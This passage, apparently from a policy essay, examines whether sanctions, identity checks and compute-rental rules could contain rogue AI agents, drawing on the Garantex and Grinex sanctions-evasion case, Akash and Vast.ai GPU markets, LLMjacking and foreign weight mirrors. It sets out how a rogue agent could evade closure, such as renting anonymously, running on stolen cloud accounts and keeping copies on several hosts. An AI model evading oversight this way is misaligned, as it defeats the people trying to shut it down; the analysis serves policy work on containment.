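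2. On March 6, 2025, the U.S. Secret Service (2025) seized three of Garantex's web domains. American, German and Finnish authorities froze more than $26 million of its crypto, as the law firm Willkie (2025) reported, and Tether blocked about $28 million in its wallets.

3. Four days later, about 5 billion of Garantex's A7A5 tokens went to an address that destroys them. New ones appeared within ten minutes, with a clean history, according to Syrotin (2025), in *Same Garantex, Different Sauce*.

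4. Telegram channels linked to Garantex were by then advertising Grinex, which credited old customers with A7A5 equal to their frozen balances.

OFAC listed Grinex on August 14, 161 days after the seizure. Indian police had arrested one of the indicted executives, Aleksej Besciokov, but he died in custody before trial (ICIJ, *Cryptocurrency exchange Garantex lives on despite sanctions, new report unveils*, 2025).

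Syrotin's company, Global Ledger, traces crypto payments. Its totals come from his article and from Sypalo (2026), in *Grinex Processed $16.54B Before Suspension*:

| Exchange and period | Total | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Garantex, 2024 | $14.5 billion | $1.21 billion |
| Grinex, March to mid-August 2025 | $7.3 billion | $1.33 billion |
| Grinex under sanctions, to mid-April 2026 | $9.25 billion | $1.16 billion |

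Grinex's total trading volume probably understates the effect of the police operation and two rounds of sanctions, which at first appears close to zero. A third of that total was in A7A5, and Sypalo says that the token's liquidity came mainly from wash trading, in which the same people are on both sides of a trade. In USDT alone, Grinex handled about $820 million a month, roughly a third less than Garantex had handled in all.

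Grinex also lost most of its access to ordinary exchanges, and its business with them fell from about $650 million a month before the sanctions to about $170 million after. It had to rely on less visible routes. Protos' *Has Garantex-linked Grinex dodged sanctions to move $6 billion?* describes a Financial Times finding that someone destroyed and recreated over $400 million of A7A5 to hide its links to Grinex.

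Grinex finally suspended operations on April 16, 2026, because of a theft that it put at $13.1 million, about 1% of a month's volume. Binance lost far more in October and stayed open, but it could ask Tether and Circle to freeze the stolen tokens, which a sanctioned exchange presumably could not. DL News' *How crypto exchange Grinex shuttering poses ‘serious damage’* quoted the head of a crypto recovery firm, who said Russian businesses had relied on Grinex to turn roubles into usable currency.

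Some customers had already moved to other exchanges. Two rivals, ABCEX and Rapira, gained volume in the month Garantex closed, according to TRM Labs' *Grinex Emerges as Likely Garantex Rebrand*. The Polish think tank PISM seems about right in judging that crypto sanctions on Russia have had moderate results, disrupting some networks while others adapted through third countries and gaps in regulation.

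### Pressure on the firms around them

Governments have since turned to the companies that trade with sanctioned exchanges. Britain sanctioned Rapira and the much larger exchange HTX in May 2026, according to PISM's *Countering the use of crypto-assets to circumvent sanctions against Russia*. On November 6, FinCEN ordered American financial firms to stop sending money to or from MEXC. The Treasury counted $16 billion of MEXC transactions connected to sanctions evasion and cybercrime over five years. *FinCEN Ordered U.S. Financial Institutions to Cut Off MEXC Global* (2026) reports that MEXC was still dealing with Garantex and Grinex in June, two months after Grinex halted operations. Also on November 6, OFAC listed eight Canadian money services firms over transactions with Iran, according to Reuters' *US Treasury sanctions Canadian money services firms over Iran-related transactions* (2026).

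Exchanges seem to have noticed. MEXC and Bitget announced in October that they would stop serving customers in Russia and Belarus (The Moscow Times' *Crypto Exchanges Bitget, MEXC End Services for Customers in Russia and Belarus* (2026)), though the announcement came too late to help MEXC. KuCoin did the same nine days later (The Moscow Times' *Crypto Exchange KuCoin Ends Services for Users in Russia and Belarus* (2026)).

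The order against MEXC came more than four and a half years after the first listing of Garantex. The Treasury kept going because billions of dollars and a hostile state were involved. It would be very unlikely to pursue three layers of foreign companies over an agent that spends $200 a week, unless that agent had done something terrible.

### Renting a GPU from a stranger

On a decentralised GPU market, many separate owners rent out their processors. Akash, one of the older ones, works like an auction:

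1. A renter describes the machine it wants, names a maximum price and puts a deposit into escrow from a crypto wallet.
2. Owners bid for the job, and the renter picks one.
3. The owner's machine runs the renter's software and draws payment from the deposit until the renter stops or the money runs out.

The protocol identifies renters only by a wallet address. Other markets are run by ordinary companies, such as Vast.ai, which lists other people's machines and generally asks renters for an email address and a means of payment, but not a passport. These markets check owners' machines more carefully than renters' identities because renters complain when a machine is slower than advertised.

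An identity rule could bind Vast.ai fairly easily, because it has managers and a bank account. Akash has companies and front ends around it, but the underlying market would raise the same problem as Tornado Cash. Regulators could still put the duty on each GPU's owner, since a rented GPU, unlike a smart contract, is a physical machine in somebody's building. However, finding thousands of small owners in many countries would be slow.

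The capacity of these markets is tiny by the standards of large clouds. Akash had only hundreds of GPUs to rent in 2025, when a single xAI data centre in Memphis held about 200,000. Larger claims deserve suspicion. The market io.net showed about 600,000 connected GPUs in April 2024, but the number fell to about 10,000 after it tightened its defences against fake machines. (Some real machines dropped out too because their owners had not updated their software.)

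Akash has several hundred GPUs, which is too few for frontier training but plenty for an agent that needs only one. Kimi K3 would be harder to run there because it needs 20 H100s with fast connections between them, and few small owners have such a setup.

An agent avoiding identity checks would more likely rent from small hosts in countries that don't require them than from providers in mainland China. Chinese law has required real names for many internet services since 2017, and Alibaba's cloud business verifies customers before renting them servers there.

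### Stolen cloud access

Criminals can also avoid identity checks by using somebody else's account. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes criminals who break into companies' cloud accounts and run AI models at the victims' expense. Often one group breaks in and another resells the access. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day in some cases, and a total of $1 million at some organisations.

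Checks on new customers would not stop people from using stolen accounts, just as they would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from misusing accounts. Stricter checks might even increase demand for stolen accounts. Spending limits and quick alerts would probably help more, and cloud companies could offer them without a new law.

Stolen access to AI models is cheap but unreliable. One reseller charges about $60 a month for models that would legitimately cost $100–250, according to *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026). The reseller has also announced several outages, probably because victims discovered the theft and revoked the keys. A student cheating on homework can wait out an outage, but an agent whose own reasoning runs on the stolen account stops working when the account closes, unless it has a backup.

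### Weights on foreign sites

Moving a weights file costs almost nothing. If Hugging Face removed a model, people could get it from ModelScope, a Chinese site that Alibaba runs, or from file-sharing networks. The French developer Mistral has released some of its own models through file-sharing links, so using them doesn't require criminal skill. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, but Chinese developers get the files from mirror sites.

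Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models, which is partly why Congress advanced a bill to promote American ones. China's rules on releasing models mainly protect the Chinese public. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to people in mainland China has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion. These requirements exempt developers who do not serve the Chinese public, so it is unclear whether they cover a model posted for users abroad.

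Beijing could change this, and the export controls it is reportedly considering would go further than any current American limit on open weights. It used similar controls in 2020, when it added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports and so gained a say in any sale of TikTok. New controls would keep agents from obtaining future Chinese models but wouldn't affect those DeepSeek and Zhipu have already released.

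The claim that restrictions only move the activity elsewhere is close to correct for model weights that are already public, but much weaker for compute rental and agent payments.

### What moving costs an agent

Moving abroad or to an unregulated market defeats the restriction only if the agent does about as well there as before. An agent that earns little more than it spends may do worse after moving.

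Suppose an agent earns $200 a week and prepays $170 for a GPU, for a profit of $30. Its host then closes its account, and it loses a day of work finding another host. It also has to use a less convenient exchange that takes 5% of its income. That week it earns $171, keeps $163 after the fee, and loses $7 after paying for the GPU. It loses more if the first host doesn't refund the unused rent.

The restriction would barely affect an agent that earns $2,000 a week, or one that steals its computing and so pays no rent. It would therefore remove the least successful agents, which has some value, but leave the most capable or most criminal ones. The delay in finding a new host would also slow copying. If hosts close one of the rentals used by a family of copies every three days, and finding a new host takes four days, the family shrinks.

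### Do closures reduce criminal revenue?

The closure of Hydra, a Russian-language market that dominated the darknet drug trade, was much more effective than Garantex's first listing. German police seized Hydra's servers on April 5, 2022, the same day as the listing. By Chainalysis's count, the average daily revenue of all darknet markets fell 89%, from $4.2 million just before the seizure to $447,000 just after. Annual revenue fell from $3.1 billion in 2021 to $1.5 billion in 2022, and recovered only to about $1.7 billion in 2023.

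After Hydra closed, its customers could find other sellers, but they had to learn whom to trust, and no rival was ready to take over the whole business. Garantex's operators had registered a successor three months before their exchange was shut down. Surprise probably explains part of the difference, which is a reason to be wary of rules that give every host a year's notice. A rogue agent could also prepare, by keeping copies on several hosts before any of them closes its account.

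Totals for all crypto crime are less useful, since they can rise just because a government has added names to a sanctions list. TRM Labs estimates that illicit wallets received $85.9 billion in 2021, $75.4 billion in 2022 and $73.3 billion in 2023, and that the total fell again in 2024 before rising in 2025. It attributes the 2025 rise partly to stricter sanctions enforcement, presumably because payments to a newly sanctioned company start to count as illicit.

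### An argument for both sides

Industries argue that if one country acts alone, the activity will move elsewhere. If only American hosts had to check passports, the argument goes, they would lose customers to hosts in Singapore or Brazil and the agent would keep running. Circle makes the same argument when it warns about offshore dollar coins, as do those who warn that limits on American open models would help Chinese ones. The argument persuades legislators because the lost business would be at home and the benefit is uncertain.

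Officials have treated evasion as a reason to extend restrictions rather than drop them. After the US restricted chip sales to China, Chinese companies rented the chips abroad, so the House voted to control rentals and the Commerce Department wrote its November rule. When Grinex replaced Garantex, the Treasury sanctioned Grinex and then targeted the exchanges that served it.

Which conclusion prevails seems to depend on who would have to comply with the new rules, as it did with crypto. After a rogue AI incident, evidence that the agent had moved to a foreign host would probably lead to sanctions on that host much sooner than to identity checks in the United States.

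### How long would coordination take?

The obvious answer to displacement is for many countries to adopt the same rule. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, tried this for crypto. In June 2019 it extended its travel rule to crypto firms, which must pass on the names of senders and recipients for transfers above $1,000. FinCEN had said a month earlier that the American version already covered crypto. Other places followed at very different speeds:

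| Place | Travel rule in force for crypto |
|---|---|
| Singapore | January 2020 |
| South Korea | March 2022 |
| Japan | June 2023 |
| United Kingdom | September 2023 |
| European Union | December 2024 |

FATF reported in June 2025, six years after setting the standard, that such a law had passed in 85 of the 117 jurisdictions that answered its survey and did not prohibit crypto firms. It rated only 41 of 138 jurisdictions as at least largely compliant with its wider crypto standard.

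The gaps caused trouble even for companies that wanted to comply. A British exchange sending $5,000 to a firm in a country with no rule might find that the firm had no system for receiving the customer's details. The exchange would then have to refuse the transfer, or send it and accept the risk.

FATF had also been setting standards since 1989, and it can publicly list countries with weak controls, which makes banks wary of doing business there. Compute rental has no such body, so an international identity standard for GPU hosts could easily take longer than six years if governments started from nothing after an incident.

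A few governments can move much faster when they control the supply. The US restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands, which make most of the other leading machines, had their own controls in force by September 2023. The US could try something similar with GPUs by making customer checks a condition of selling advanced chips to foreign data centres, as the November rule does in a limited way. Large new data centres would have to agree to the checks, but someone with eight older GPUs in a garage would not.
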